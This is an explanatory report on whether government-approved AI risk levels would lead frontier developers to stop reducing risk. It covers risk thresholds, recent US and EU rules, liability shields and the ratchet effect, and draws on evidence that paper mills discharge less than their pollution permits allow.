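# Do government-approved AI risk levels stop developers from reducing risk further?

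## What does it mean for a government to approve a level of AI risk?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Researchers and governments worry that these models could help someone acquire a biological weapon or attack a power grid, or could escape human control. Each time a developer trains or releases a model, it accepts some risk of such harms, and it mostly decides for itself how much risk is too much. Some researchers and legislators want governments to set that level, or at least approve it. One objection is that this would create a ceiling effect, where a developer that has met the approved level stops reducing risk because it has no reason to spend more on safety. Whether this happens depends in part on what exactly a government would be approving.

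### Risk, capability and compute

A risk tolerance is the highest level of risk that a developer or regulator will accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses the term "risk threshold" for this. Risk combines the likelihood and severity of harm, so a full statement of a tolerance specifies both, such as no more than a certain chance, over a year, of an event that kills at least a certain number of people. An approved level is a risk tolerance that a government has set, endorsed or accepted as sufficient.

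In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found no clear risk tolerances in developers' practice. The companies' safety frameworks, which are published policies on which risks or capabilities trigger which safety measures, relied on capability thresholds instead. These describe what a model can do. A developer might promise, for example, to add stronger safeguards before it releases any model that can give a novice real help towards a biological weapon. Capabilities are easier to test than risk is to estimate, but they are only a proxy for risk, which also depends on who gets access to the model, how many of them mean harm, and how well society has prepared. Compute thresholds, which are based on the number of operations used to train a model, are a cruder proxy. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Koessler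 and colleagues would use compute only to pick out the models that deserve a closer look.

A capability threshold can be derived from a risk tolerance. The developer or regulator first sets the tolerance, then maps how a capability could lead to harm, and then finds the point at which the estimated risk would exceed the tolerance without added safeguards. That point becomes the capability threshold. (US nuclear regulators use their numerical safety goals in a similar way, to decide which safety measures to require.) Conversely, any capability threshold, together with its safeguards, implies some risk tolerance, even if nobody has worked out what it is. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) note in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that such thresholds can encode tolerances implicitly. So a government that approves a capability threshold has also approved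 a level of risk, though perhaps one that neither it nor the developer could state.

Koessler and colleagues collect several explicit risk thresholds from other industries. The US Federal Aviation Administration holds that failures which would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. At that rate, an airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year would suffer such a failure about once in 330,000 years. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and as "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Between the two, the operator must keep the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), reducing it until the cost of doing more is grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

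No technical fact determines these figures. Koessler and colleagues cite a cross-industry survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the country and industry. They found that most regulators seem to have reviewed the limits used elsewhere and copied them.

A numerical risk limit also means little until the regulator has defined what it covers. The US rules for rocket launches once had three separate limits of 30 in a million, for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. The regulator later replaced them with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three together. This barely changed the total risk allowed, because the old limits added up to 90 in a million. The choices are harder for AI. For example, a regulator must decide whether the limit applies to all the harm that follows a release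 or only to the increase over what criminals could do without the model. Koessler and colleagues warn that if the second option lets developers count competitors' expected models in the baseline, each can behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

### Three forms of approval

A government can set a numerical risk level itself, accept one that the developer has chosen, or let a release proceed and so approve whatever risk comes with it. Most current AI rules take one of the last two approaches.

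The aviation regulator sets the number. The closest thing in AI is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Under the draft, as described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before any deployment, internal or external. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI, the AI testing centre in the Commerce Department, could also hold a company to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow. Most of these measures would take 18 months to come into effect. The safety standards need not specify a tolerable level of risk, though, and could instead be a list of tests and safeguards.

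The EU relies on risk levels that developers choose. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is voluntary, but signing it gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with the AI Act. Signatories write their own acceptance criteria for each systemic risk, largely in terms of capabilities, and commit not to proceed with a model that fails them. The second draft, which Raman and colleagues quote, already asked developers to state the conditions under which they would stop because their safeguards could not keep risk "below an unacceptable level", which the developer defines. The Commission's AI Office receives the resulting framework, and if it raises no objection, the developer has something close to an approved level. Article 9 of the Act, which governs high-risk AI systems, doesn't set a numerical level either. It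 requires that the residual risk, which remains after safety measures, be "judged to be acceptable".

California requires less. Under SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how they set thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. The statute defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, but it describes the likelihood only as "foreseeable and material". The legislature thus defined the severity of the harm and left developers to decide how likely it can acceptably be. No official has to find a developer's thresholds good enough, so the state accepts them only in the sense that it doesn't object, and it is a stretch to call that approval. New York's RAISE Act works in much the same way. Governor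 Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to the Californian law. An earlier version would have let the state enforce a ban on deploying any model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", though it also gave no figure for likelihood.

In September 2026, the White House made its own agreement with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. The pledges are voluntary, and the companies write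 the standards.

Letting a release proceed is the hardest form of approval to define, and the one the US government has come closest to practising. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly imposes no licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) describes this action as a directive to halt their foreign use. Anthropic withdrew the models and could not restore them until 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system and adds that the administration has not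 published the framework, so outsiders do not even know which models it covers.

A White House official told CNBC, for its July report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), that the White House does not approve private companies' releases. But developers can infer from past releases what the government will accept. If a model with certain safeguards was released without trouble, the next model with the same safeguards probably will be too, and a level of risk has been approved in practice without anyone having stated it. In a legal criticism of the June order, *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) faults it for leaving the framework optional. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objects that the order relies on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking. In ordinary rulemaking,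 an agency would have to put a proposed risk level in writing and defend it.

Two bills in Congress would write this gatekeeping into law. The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Senator Adam Schiff introduced it on 3 December 2026, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service, and Hashim and colleagues see it as formalising what the administration already does. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that the FRONTIER Act, as Representative Jay Obernolte sponsored it in July, would set uniform national standards for audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. Representative Lori Trahan's revised version would let the government block dangerous models but would set no binding federal safety standards. Both bills would leave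 much of the checking to independent verification organisations, and neither would override stronger state laws. As of 4 December, neither they nor the SAFE draft had become law. Congress has been slow with AI bills generally. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

No government appears to have approved a numerical probability of AI catastrophe as of early December 2026. According to Raman and colleagues, 27 countries and the EU announced at the Seoul summit in May 2024 that they intended to define thresholds for severe AI risk before the next summit, in Paris. The Paris summit, held in February 2025, produced no figure. The unpublished US framework could contain one, but this seems unlikely because those responsible for the framework deny that they approve anything.

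### The case for letting governments decide

Koessler and colleagues call regulators "the most legitimate actors" to define risk tolerances, partly because a developer that releases a dangerous model imposes most of the risk on people outside the company. Deciding how much risk is acceptable means putting a value on lives, weighing the interests of future generations and choosing how cautious to be when the estimates are poor. These are value judgements rather than engineering ones, and companies already make them implicitly with every release.

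They also argue that setting a limit in advance guards against motivated reasoning, because a company that has spent heavily on a model has strong incentives to judge the risk tolerable once it sees the estimate. A common unit such as expected deaths would also let a regulator hold cyberattacks and biological weapons to the same level of risk, whereas separate capability thresholds may be stricter for one than for the other. Their last argument matters most for the ceiling effect. Because a risk tolerance leaves the choice of safety measures to the developer, they expect that it could continuously push developers to innovate in safety and lower its cost. That may be right about the cost of meeting the tolerance, but developers would not necessarily use the savings to reduce risk further.

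Their recommendation is more modest than the phrase about legitimacy suggests. They want tolerances to inform decisions but not determine them, because estimates of AI risk are still so unreliable. They advise companies to start experimenting and regulators to "explore the area". They also concede that a binding tolerance rewards artificially low estimates, so a regulator might have to produce its own estimates.

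Raman and colleagues want limits in place before harm occurs, and they accept "good, not perfect" thresholds with generous safety margins. They too want governments to codify such limits after many parties have deliberated. But their definition of intolerable risk includes inequality, economic loss and unwelcome changes in social values as well as threats to public safety. A single approved number is hard to imagine for all of these, because unwelcome changes in values have no unit comparable to deaths per year.

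*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence against leaving thresholds to developers and supports a role for the state, but it gives little support to a number that a regulator picks alone. In the autumn of 2024, the researchers invited 379 experts from government, business, academia and civil society, and 166 took part. They rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The idea that AI companies alone should set thresholds had the lowest mean score in the survey (−1.43). Respondents worried that conflicts of interest could influence the process (1.54) and that companies would downplay risks to stay within a limit (1.44). But they did not want governments to act alone either (−0.42), and they were neutral on a split in which, for example, governments fix the outer bounds and companies set their own levels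 inside them (−0.03). They favoured panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people (1.08), with thresholds that public authorities could enforce (1.46). The survey did not ask whether thresholds were a good idea in the first place, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that this may have skewed the answers.

The respondents supported setting a level above which risk is unacceptable (1.25), but they also supported a lower level below which risk is broadly acceptable and needs no additional safety measures (0.91). The lower level is, by design, a point at which developers can stop reducing risk. Many people who want approved levels evidently think it is reasonable to stop once risk is low enough. For them, the dispute is over where that point lies and whether a developer would stop well before reaching it.

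### Stalling, drifting and backfiring

People who warn of a ceiling effect may mean any of three outcomes. Suppose a government approves a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 for some catastrophe. Stalling is when a developer whose models pose a risk of 1 in 1,000 cuts it to 1 in 10,000 and then stops reducing it. Drifting is when a more careful developer starts at 1 in 100,000, notices that the limit allows more risk, and lets its risk rise towards 1 in 10,000. Backfiring is when safety ends up lower than it would have been with no rule.

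Evidence of stalling, drifting or backfiring is not evidence of the others. The developer that stalled in the example still cut its risk tenfold, and if it would not have done so without the rule, the rule succeeded, though it could have achieved more. Stalling is therefore a reason to improve the rule, while only backfiring is a reason to have no rule at all. Showing that a rule backfired requires knowing what developers would have done without it, which nobody observes directly. Drifting can look like backfiring, but the careful developer might have relaxed anyway because of competition or a shortage of money, and relaxed further without a limit. When some developers drift up to the limit and others come down to it, total risk can rise or fall, depending on how many were on each side when the government set it.

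## Why might an approved level stop developers from reducing risk further?

Stalling is the easiest to explain, because it only requires that a developer has no reason left to spend more on reducing risk. Drifting and backfiring are harder to explain, because approval would normally have to weaken a reason for caution that the developer already had.

The usual way of applying a risk threshold includes a stopping point. As Koessler and colleagues describe it, a company estimates the risk before a major decision, such as a release. If the estimate is too high, the company adds safety measures and estimates again. In the simplest version, the process ends once an estimate is low enough, and the company never has to consider whether one more measure would be worth the cost.

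### The argument

Written out, the argument for a ceiling effect has four premises:

1. A developer keeps spending on safety only while the next dollar brings it at least a dollar's worth of benefit.
2. Below the approved level, reducing risk further still costs money, time or performance.
3. The government does not penalise risk below the approved level, so the law offers no return on that spending.
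4. No other return, whether from courts, customers, employees or conscience, is large enough to cover the cost.

If all four premises are true, a developer that has reached the approved level stops there. The first premise need not be cynical, because a developer can count its dread of causing a disaster among its reasons to spend. The second is true of most safety measures, though some pay for themselves. The third is true of a simple limit by definition, but a government could write a different rule, such as a tax on every unit of risk. Most of the disagreement is therefore about the fourth premise, and whether anything other than the law makes further safety worth paying for.

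The premises explain why a developer might stop reducing risk at the approved level, but not why one already below that level would let its risk rise toward it. That developer must have had some reason to be below the level, and a limit alone does not remove that reason. Approval might remove it by protecting the developer from lawsuits or by changing what its managers think they are allowed to do. Approval might also give the developer a reason not to reduce risk further, if the regulator responds to good results with a stricter limit.

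### A worked example

The following illustration uses invented figures. A developer chooses *r*, the probability that its models cause a catastrophe in a given year. With no safety effort the probability would be *r*₀, and bringing it down to *r* costs *k*·ln(*r*₀/*r*) a year, where ln is the natural logarithm. Under this formula every halving of risk costs the same amount (about 0.69*k*), whether it is from 2% to 1% or from 0.02% to 0.01%. A catastrophe would cost the developer *L* in damages and lost business, so its expected loss is *r*·*L*. Its total cost is

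*k*·ln(*r*₀/*r*) + *r*·*L*.

At risk level *r*, reducing risk a little further costs *k*/*r* per unit of probability and saves *L*. The developer keeps reducing risk until the two are equal, at *r* = *k*/*L*. The starting risk *r*₀ affects how much the developer spends but not where it stops.

Suppose *k* is $50 million and *L* is $50 billion. The developer then chooses a risk of 0.1% a year. But the catastrophe would do $10 trillion of harm to society as a whole, and a developer that took all of that harm into account would reduce the risk to 0.0005% a year. This developer stops at 0.1% because it bears only one two-hundredth of the loss.

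| Case | Risk the developer chooses | Expected harm to society per year |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.1% | $10 billion |
| Limit of 0.01% | 0.01% | $1 billion |
| Limit of 1% | 0.1% | $10 billion |
| Limit of 1%, with liability cut by 90% | 1% | $100 billion |
| Developer bears all the harm | 0.0005% | $50 million |

Under a risk limit of 0.01%, with a penalty heavy enough to make it obey, the developer spends another $115 million a year on safety. This reduces its own expected loss by only $45 million, so it would not have done it voluntarily. The developer then stops there, because halving the remaining risk would cost it $35 million and save it only $2.5 million, although it would save society $500 million. It would voluntarily go below 0.01% only if a catastrophe would cost it more than $500 billion, which is probably more than it could pay.

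A limit of 1% changes nothing on its own, because the developer's risk was already a tenth of that. But if approval also removes 90% of what the developer stands to lose, *L* falls to $5 billion and the developer's preferred risk rises to 1%. The developer then cuts its safety spending by $115 million, and expected harm rises by $90 billion.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a more elaborate model and reaches a similar result through a different mechanism. It finds that a weak standard can lower safety if it applies only to the companies that adapt a general-purpose AI model.

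### When approval protects a developer from lawsuits

The 90% cut represents a compliance defence, a rule under which meeting a government standard reduces or removes liability for harm. American courts have generally treated compliance with a regulation as evidence of reasonable care, but not as a complete defence. Legislatures can change that, and several AI proposals would do so.

The March 2025 version of California's SB 813, for example, would have let private organisations chosen by the state's Attorney General certify AI models. A developer sued for injury or property damage could have escaped liability by showing that the model was certified at the time, unless the claim was for intentional misconduct. The Attorney General would have had to decide whether each certifier's plan ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk", so the state would have accepted a level of risk that a private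 body had worked out. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's legislative analysis, *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), objected that people with immunity have less reason to plan and act carefully, and that injured people would have to absorb losses they did not cause.

The case for such a trade is that the standard can require more of developers than the courts would. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that developers who volunteer for certification be protected from lawsuits over harm that users do with their models. Ball, then a fellow at Fathom, the organisation that sponsored SB 813, compares AI to electricity and the telephone network, whose providers aren't liable for every crime customers commit with them. On this view, lawsuits are also a poor guide to safe conduct, because few reach trial, juries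 award very different sums for similar injuries, and lawyers pursue whoever has the most money.

The worked example supports part of this. If certification requires a risk of 0.01%, removing liability does no harm at first, because liability alone would only have brought the developer to 0.1%. Removing it does harm when the standard is looser than what the developer would have chosen under full liability, or when the standard stays fixed while safety gets cheaper. If *k* fell to $2.5 million, a developer with full liability would reduce its risk to 0.005% without being required to, while one that had lost 90% of its liability would stay at 0.01%.

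Ball's design has several safeguards against this. A developer that acts recklessly or deceitfully loses the liability shield, and it remains liable if a model escapes from the company's own systems and causes harm. The government could also revoke a lax certifier's licence. Every developer it had certified would then lose protection, so each would have a reason to care how strictly the certifier judged the others. Ball also offers weaker versions of the shield. In one, protection stops at a certain amount of damage, such as $500 million. In another, certification creates only a presumption of reasonable care, which the injured party can try to rebut. The cap on damage matters most for catastrophic risk, because it would leave the developer liable for the largest losses.

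An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would do the reverse and protect developers from liability for the largest harms. Munis (2026) reported in April, in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, that a frontier developer with a public safety plan would not be liable for an incident that killed or seriously injured 100 or more people, or did more than $1 billion of property damage, unless it caused the incident intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked on rival bills, called the plan "a very weak requirement" for near-total protection. The experts Munis consulted thought the bill was unlikely to pass. The bill is close to the worst case in the table, which combines a loose requirement with a large cut in liability, but under the bill the developer also writes the requirement itself.

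California's bill, SB 813, has become more promising. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that it had stalled that year and that Fathom would bring it back in 2026 with a different legal protection. A later California Assembly analysis describes the certifiers as auditors who can judge whether a model exceeds the minimum requirements. An auditor who can recognise extra safety could give developers some reason to provide it.

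Developers can also gain protection that no statute grants. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that a duty to achieve a safe outcome, though apparently absolute, softens once a regulator issues guidance on how to meet it. Regulators find it hard to justify harsh penalties for isolated failures when nobody can eliminate risk, so the duty becomes one of "due diligence", which is stricter than ordinary reasonable care but well short of absolute. A developer that has followed the guidance then has a decent argument for leniency.

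Reduced liability may also weaken the pressure insurers put on developers. An insurer that expects to pay for a developer's accidents can demand precautions or charge reckless developers higher premiums. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a 2025 article on frontier AI, points out that how far this pressure extends depends on how much the insured company is liable for. If a compliance defence blocks a claim, the insurer doesn't have to pay it and has no reason to demand the precaution that might have prevented the accident.

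### When good results bring a stricter limit

The reasoning so far applies to a fixed limit. If the regulator can tighten it, a developer has to consider that good results may lead to a stricter limit. Economists call the resulting caution the ratchet effect, and they first noticed it in Soviet planning. Bhaskar recounts in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* that a factory that met or beat its target received a higher one for the following years, so managers had less reason to try hard. Weitzman (1980) modeled this mathematically in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, with the firm weighing the reward for doing better now against the harder targets that will follow.

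The same calculation can stop a developer from using even a cheap safety measure. Suppose engineers at the developer that has stalled at 0.01% find a trick that would halve the risk of this year's model for $1 million. The trick would save $2.5 million in expected losses, for a net gain of $1.5 million. But if the regulator sees the result and permanently lowers the limit to 0.005%, every later model must meet that limit, and the trick may not work on them. If the developer then has to pay the usual $35 million for a halving, it would lose about $32 million in each later year. It is better off not using the trick, or using it and hiding the result.

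The problem depends on the regulator knowing less than the firm. *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) assumes a planner who doesn't know what a firm is capable of and must rely on incentives. AI regulators are far from knowing how safe a model could be. If they did know, they wouldn't need to learn it from the developer's results, and the developer would gain nothing by holding back.

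Competition can weaken the ratchet effect. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports experiments in which employers could respond to high output by raising requirements or cutting pay. Workers held back substantially when there was no competition in the labour market, but competition almost eliminated this. An AI developer usually can't switch regulators as a worker switches employers. But if the regulator bases a single industry-wide limit on the best result any developer achieves, holding back helps a developer only if its rivals hold back too. The ratchet effect should be strongest when the regulator sets each developer's limit from that developer's own record.

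Expecting a stricter limit can also encourage effort. A firm that believes tighter rules are coming whatever it does may buy better equipment early, to avoid replacing it later. Shimshack and Ward (2008), in *Enforcement and Over-Compliance*, mention this as one explanation for why some factories pollute less than the law allows. Announcing a timetable of future limits should therefore encourage early improvement, while threatening to tighten limits when firms do well should discourage it.

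### When a limit changes what seems permitted

A limit may also change how people see the conduct it covers. The best-known evidence comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents often collected their children late. After four weeks of observation, six centres picked at random began to charge 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of more than ten minutes. Late pickups at these centres rose from an average of about 8 a week per centre to about 16. The fine ended after twelve weeks, but the average was about 19 in the last four weeks of the study. At the four centres without a fine, the average fell slightly, from 10 to about 8.

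Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say they can't tell from their data which is right. The first is that the fine gave parents information. The contract hadn't covered lateness, so parents didn't know what would happen if they abused the teachers' patience, and they were careful. The fine led them to believe that $2.70 was the worst that could happen, and they still believed this after it ended. The second is that the fine changed a norm. Parents had seen the extra time as a kindness they shouldn't take advantage of, and the fine turned it into a service they could buy. In a related experiment, people who were offered a tiny payment for each correct answer on an IQ test did worse than people who were offered none, which suggests that merely mentioning money can change how people understand a task.

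Both explanations could apply to an approved level. Without any rule, a developer that imposes a 0.1% risk doesn't know how courts, legislators or the public would react if they found out. If the government then approves 1%, the developer learns that officials will accept 0.5%. Staff who used to think they should remove any avoidable risk may start to treat the approved level as an allowance. Either change would lower *L* in the worked example, if *L* includes disgrace and guilt as well as damages. The day-care result also suggests that repealing a bad limit might not restore the earlier caution.

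The analogy is loose, however, because parents paid a fine of only $2.70, and exceeding an approved level of catastrophic risk would presumably cost a developer far more. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would have worked. Researchers who later put the day-care situation to people in survey experiments found that fines reduced lateness, as standard theory predicts, and that behaviour returned to normal when the fines ended. Surveys measure what people say they would do, so they don't refute the field study, but one result from ten day-care centres is weak evidence for a claim about large companies.

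### Why firms might do better than the limit

Overcompliance, meaning performance better than the limit requires, puzzled economists because it seems to contradict the argument above. They have since proposed several explanations, each of which gives a reason why further safety might still benefit developers.

A firm that cannot control or measure its performance exactly has to leave a margin to stay within a limit. Shimshack and Ward express a factory's incentive to pollute less as *P* × *F*′(*z*), where *z* is the pollution the factory aims for, *P* is the chance that the regulator punishes a violation, and *F*′(*z*) is how fast the expected fine rises as the factory aims higher. If pollution always came out exactly as planned, *F*′ would be zero below the limit, and a factory already there would have no reason to cut pollution further. With random variation, *F*′ is positive below the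 limit too, because aiming a little lower makes an accidental violation less likely.

Suppose that the natural logarithm of the measured risk is normally distributed around that of the true risk with a standard deviation of 0.5, so that a typical error multiplies or divides the estimate by about 1.6. (This follows a convention in water pollution, where US regulators presume that the logarithm of a discharge is normally distributed, according to EPA's *Beyond Compliance* (2001), the proceedings of a workshop at the US Environmental Protection Agency.) A developer that wants a 95% chance of passing must aim 1.645 standard deviations below the limit, which is about 0.44 of the limit (e⁻⁰·⁸²). If the limit is 0.01%, it aims at 0.0044%, which costs it another $41 million a year. It would aim at 0.19 of the limit if the standard deviation were 1, and at 0.85 if it were 0.1.

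A developer that aims at 0.44 of the limit still stops reducing risk once it reaches that level. If measurement improves, the margin shrinks and true risk can rise towards the limit. Uncertainty can even allow true risk to exceed the limit if the developer controls the measurement. For example, a developer that can commission five independent estimates and submit the lowest has a 95% chance of passing even if the true risk is about 6% above the limit. One remedy that Koessler and colleagues suggest for artificially low estimates is to have separate assessors estimate separate steps, such as acquiring a biological weapon's ingredients and releasing the weapon, which makes it harder for anyone to manipulate the total estimate.

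**Measures that serve other ends.** Firms often can't improve one thing at a time. Paper mills treat their waste water biologically, which removes both solids and substances that use up oxygen, so a mill that struggles to meet the limit on one may end up far below the limit on the other. Equipment also comes in fixed sizes, and the smallest size that meets a limit may cut pollution by more than the limit requires. Sometimes the extra improvement pays for itself. *Beyond Compliance* reports that the oil company Conoco cut emissions from 16 natural gas wells to almost zero. Conoco had a reason to go well below the limit because wells under a second, lower threshold didn't need air-pollution permits. The project cost $560,000, but it saved $60,000 a year in gas and avoided more than $2 million in compliance costs.

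**Buyers may pay for extra safety.** Shimshack and Ward credit Arora and Gangopadhyay, among others, with showing that customers who care about the environment can make it profitable to exceed legal requirements. In Arora and Gangopadhyay's 1995 model, firms compete partly on how clean they are, and one firm exceeds the legal minimum to attract customers who will pay for it. Similarly, DuPont put 25% recycled material into the plastic it sold for envelopes because Federal Express and the US Postal Service wanted it, but left it out of the same plastic sold for building and protective clothing, where customers hadn't asked for it. Raman and colleagues expect AI developers to compete in a similar way to produce the most convincing safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for its use. Such competition seems most likely for failures that hurt the customer. A bank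 that buys an AI model has good reason to pay for fewer errors in its accounts, but it gets only a tiny share of the benefit if the same model becomes less useful to terrorists.

**Forestalling stricter rules.** Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), argue that firms improve voluntarily to keep stricter laws from passing. Campaigning for a law is expensive, so firms need only improve enough that the campaign isn't worth its cost, and this may be much less than the law would have required. A developer has to guess whether its regulator will take good results as evidence that a tighter limit is unnecessary, as this theory predicts, or that one is feasible, as the ratchet effect predicts.

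**Remaining liability.** A firm that meets the standard but can still lose a lawsuit has a reason to reduce risk further. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell assumes that regulators can't tell which firms are the most dangerous, and that lawsuits deter too little when firms can't pay for all the harm they do or may never be sued. He concludes that a government often does best to use both regulation and liability, with a lower standard than it would choose if it relied on regulation alone. The more dangerous firms then exceed the standard because they fear being sued. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson similarly conclude in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (1990) that firms may take too little care when they are unsure how much a court will demand, and that a regulatory minimum can correct this.

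If either argument is right, the system is designed for firms to do more than the standard requires. The government sets a modest standard and relies on the courts to push firms past it, so adding a compliance defence later would remove that pressure. But liability can only motivate a firm up to the amount it can pay. The developer in the worked example would have to face a loss of more than $500 billion before it voluntarily reduced its risk below 0.01%. For the largest catastrophes, then, keeping liability in place gives developers a reason to stay well below a loose limit, but only a weak reason to improve on a strict one.

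### What each theory predicts

| Theory | What one should observe if it is right |
|---|---|
| No penalty below the limit | Firms that started above the limit gather just under it. Firms already below it don't react to the rule or to stricter enforcement. |
| Compliance defence | Firms below the limit become less careful after approval, but only where approval protects them from lawsuits. |
| Ratchet effect | Firms improve slowly, or hide improvements, where the regulator resets each firm's limit from its own record. |
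| Changed sense of what is permitted | Risk rises towards the limit even though liability is unchanged, and stays up after repeal. |
| Uncertain measurement | Firms with more variable results aim lower. Margins grow when enforcement tightens and shrink when measurement improves. |
| Measures that serve other ends | Performance on one risk improves when the limit on another tightens. |
| Buyers who value safety | Firms exceed the limit where customers can see the difference and benefit from it. |
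| Forestalling stricter rules | Firms improve when a new law threatens and slacken when the threat passes. |
| Remaining liability | Firms with more to lose in court exceed the limit by more, and a compliance defence narrows the gap. |

We can't learn much about a limit's effect just from how far below it firms are. A regulator that set the limit at 1% and found a developer at 0.1% might praise it for overcomplying tenfold, even if the limit had no effect. In their workshop paper on water pollution in *Beyond Compliance*, Bandyopadhyay and Horowitz list loose standards and falsified reports among six possible explanations for apparent overcompliance. A better test is whether firms that already comply change their behaviour when enforcement, liability or the limit itself changes. Shimshack and Ward tested this on American paper mills and found that mills well within their permits cut pollution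 further after the regulator fined another mill in the same state.

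## Do polluters stop at their permitted limits?

In 1992, American pulp and paper mills together released only about half of the organic waste that their permits allowed, according to a study by McClelland and Horowitz that Shimshack and Ward cite. The industry releases more ordinary water pollution than any other in the United States. The mills paid for this extra reduction. McClelland and Horowitz tested and rejected the explanation that equipment that met the limit happened to do better at no added cost. At the margin, a mill could have saved roughly $13,000 for each extra ton it released, and for most mills the extra ton would have been legal.

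Shimshack and Ward later followed 251 large mills in 28 states over 168 months between 1990 and 2004. They studied two pollutants that nearly every mill produces: organic waste, which uses up oxygen in the water as it decays, and suspended solids. They divided each mill's monthly discharge by the amount its permit allowed. This ratio averaged 38% for organic waste and 31% for solids, and in a typical month only about 1% of mills broke their limits. Both averages fell over the period, so the mills were, on average, moving further below their limits.

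The mills report these figures themselves and might understate them. Shimshack and Ward think this unlikely, because employees who deliberately misreport can go to jail. They also checked whether mills reported different discharges when inspectors were there to take samples, and found no significant difference.

Low discharges could still mean only that the permits were loose, so the more telling evidence is how the mills responded when enforcement changed.

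### How mills react to another mill's fine

State regulators rarely fined mills. Shimshack and Ward counted 39 fines for the two pollutants in the whole period, half of them for $9,000 or less, and 15 of the 28 states issued none. Because fines were so rare, other mills in the state learned from each one that the regulator was inclined to punish violations. If only violators worry about punishment, a fine should barely change an industry in which 99% of mills comply.

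In the year after a regulator fined one mill, the other mills in the state cut their discharges of organic waste and solids by an average of 2.4% of the permitted amount. That was about 6% of the organic waste and 8% of the solids they had been discharging. The estimate compares each mill's discharges with its own at other times and adjusts for the season, the year and the mill's long-term trend.

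An average like this could come entirely from a few mills close to the limit, so Shimshack and Ward estimated the response separately at several points from the cleanest mills to the dirtiest. The table gives discharges as a percentage of the permitted amount, and changes in percentage points.

| Position in the range | Organic waste: usual discharge | Change after another mill's fine | Solids: usual discharge | Change after another mill's fine |
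|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile (cleaner) | 17% | −2.6 | 13% | −2.2 |
| Median | 33% | −2.3 | 25% | −3.5 |
| 75th percentile | 55% | −3.9 | 43% | −5.3 |
| 90th percentile (dirtier) | 75% | −4.1 | 62% | −5.7 |

Every change is statistically significant, and even the 90th percentile is comfortably legal. The dirtier mills cut more in absolute terms, as one would expect of mills with more to fear. In proportion to what they were discharging, though, the cleaner ones cut most, by roughly a sixth for both pollutants. (The table describes how the whole range of discharges within a state shifted. It doesn't follow individual mills, so the mill at the median after a fine may not be the one that was there before.)

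The timing doesn't look like a coincidence. When Shimshack and Ward randomly reassigned the fines among the mills, the effect almost disappeared. A simple comparison of the years before and after a fine, excluding the fined mill, showed a drop of 5.2% for organic waste and 9.6% for solids, similar to the main estimate.

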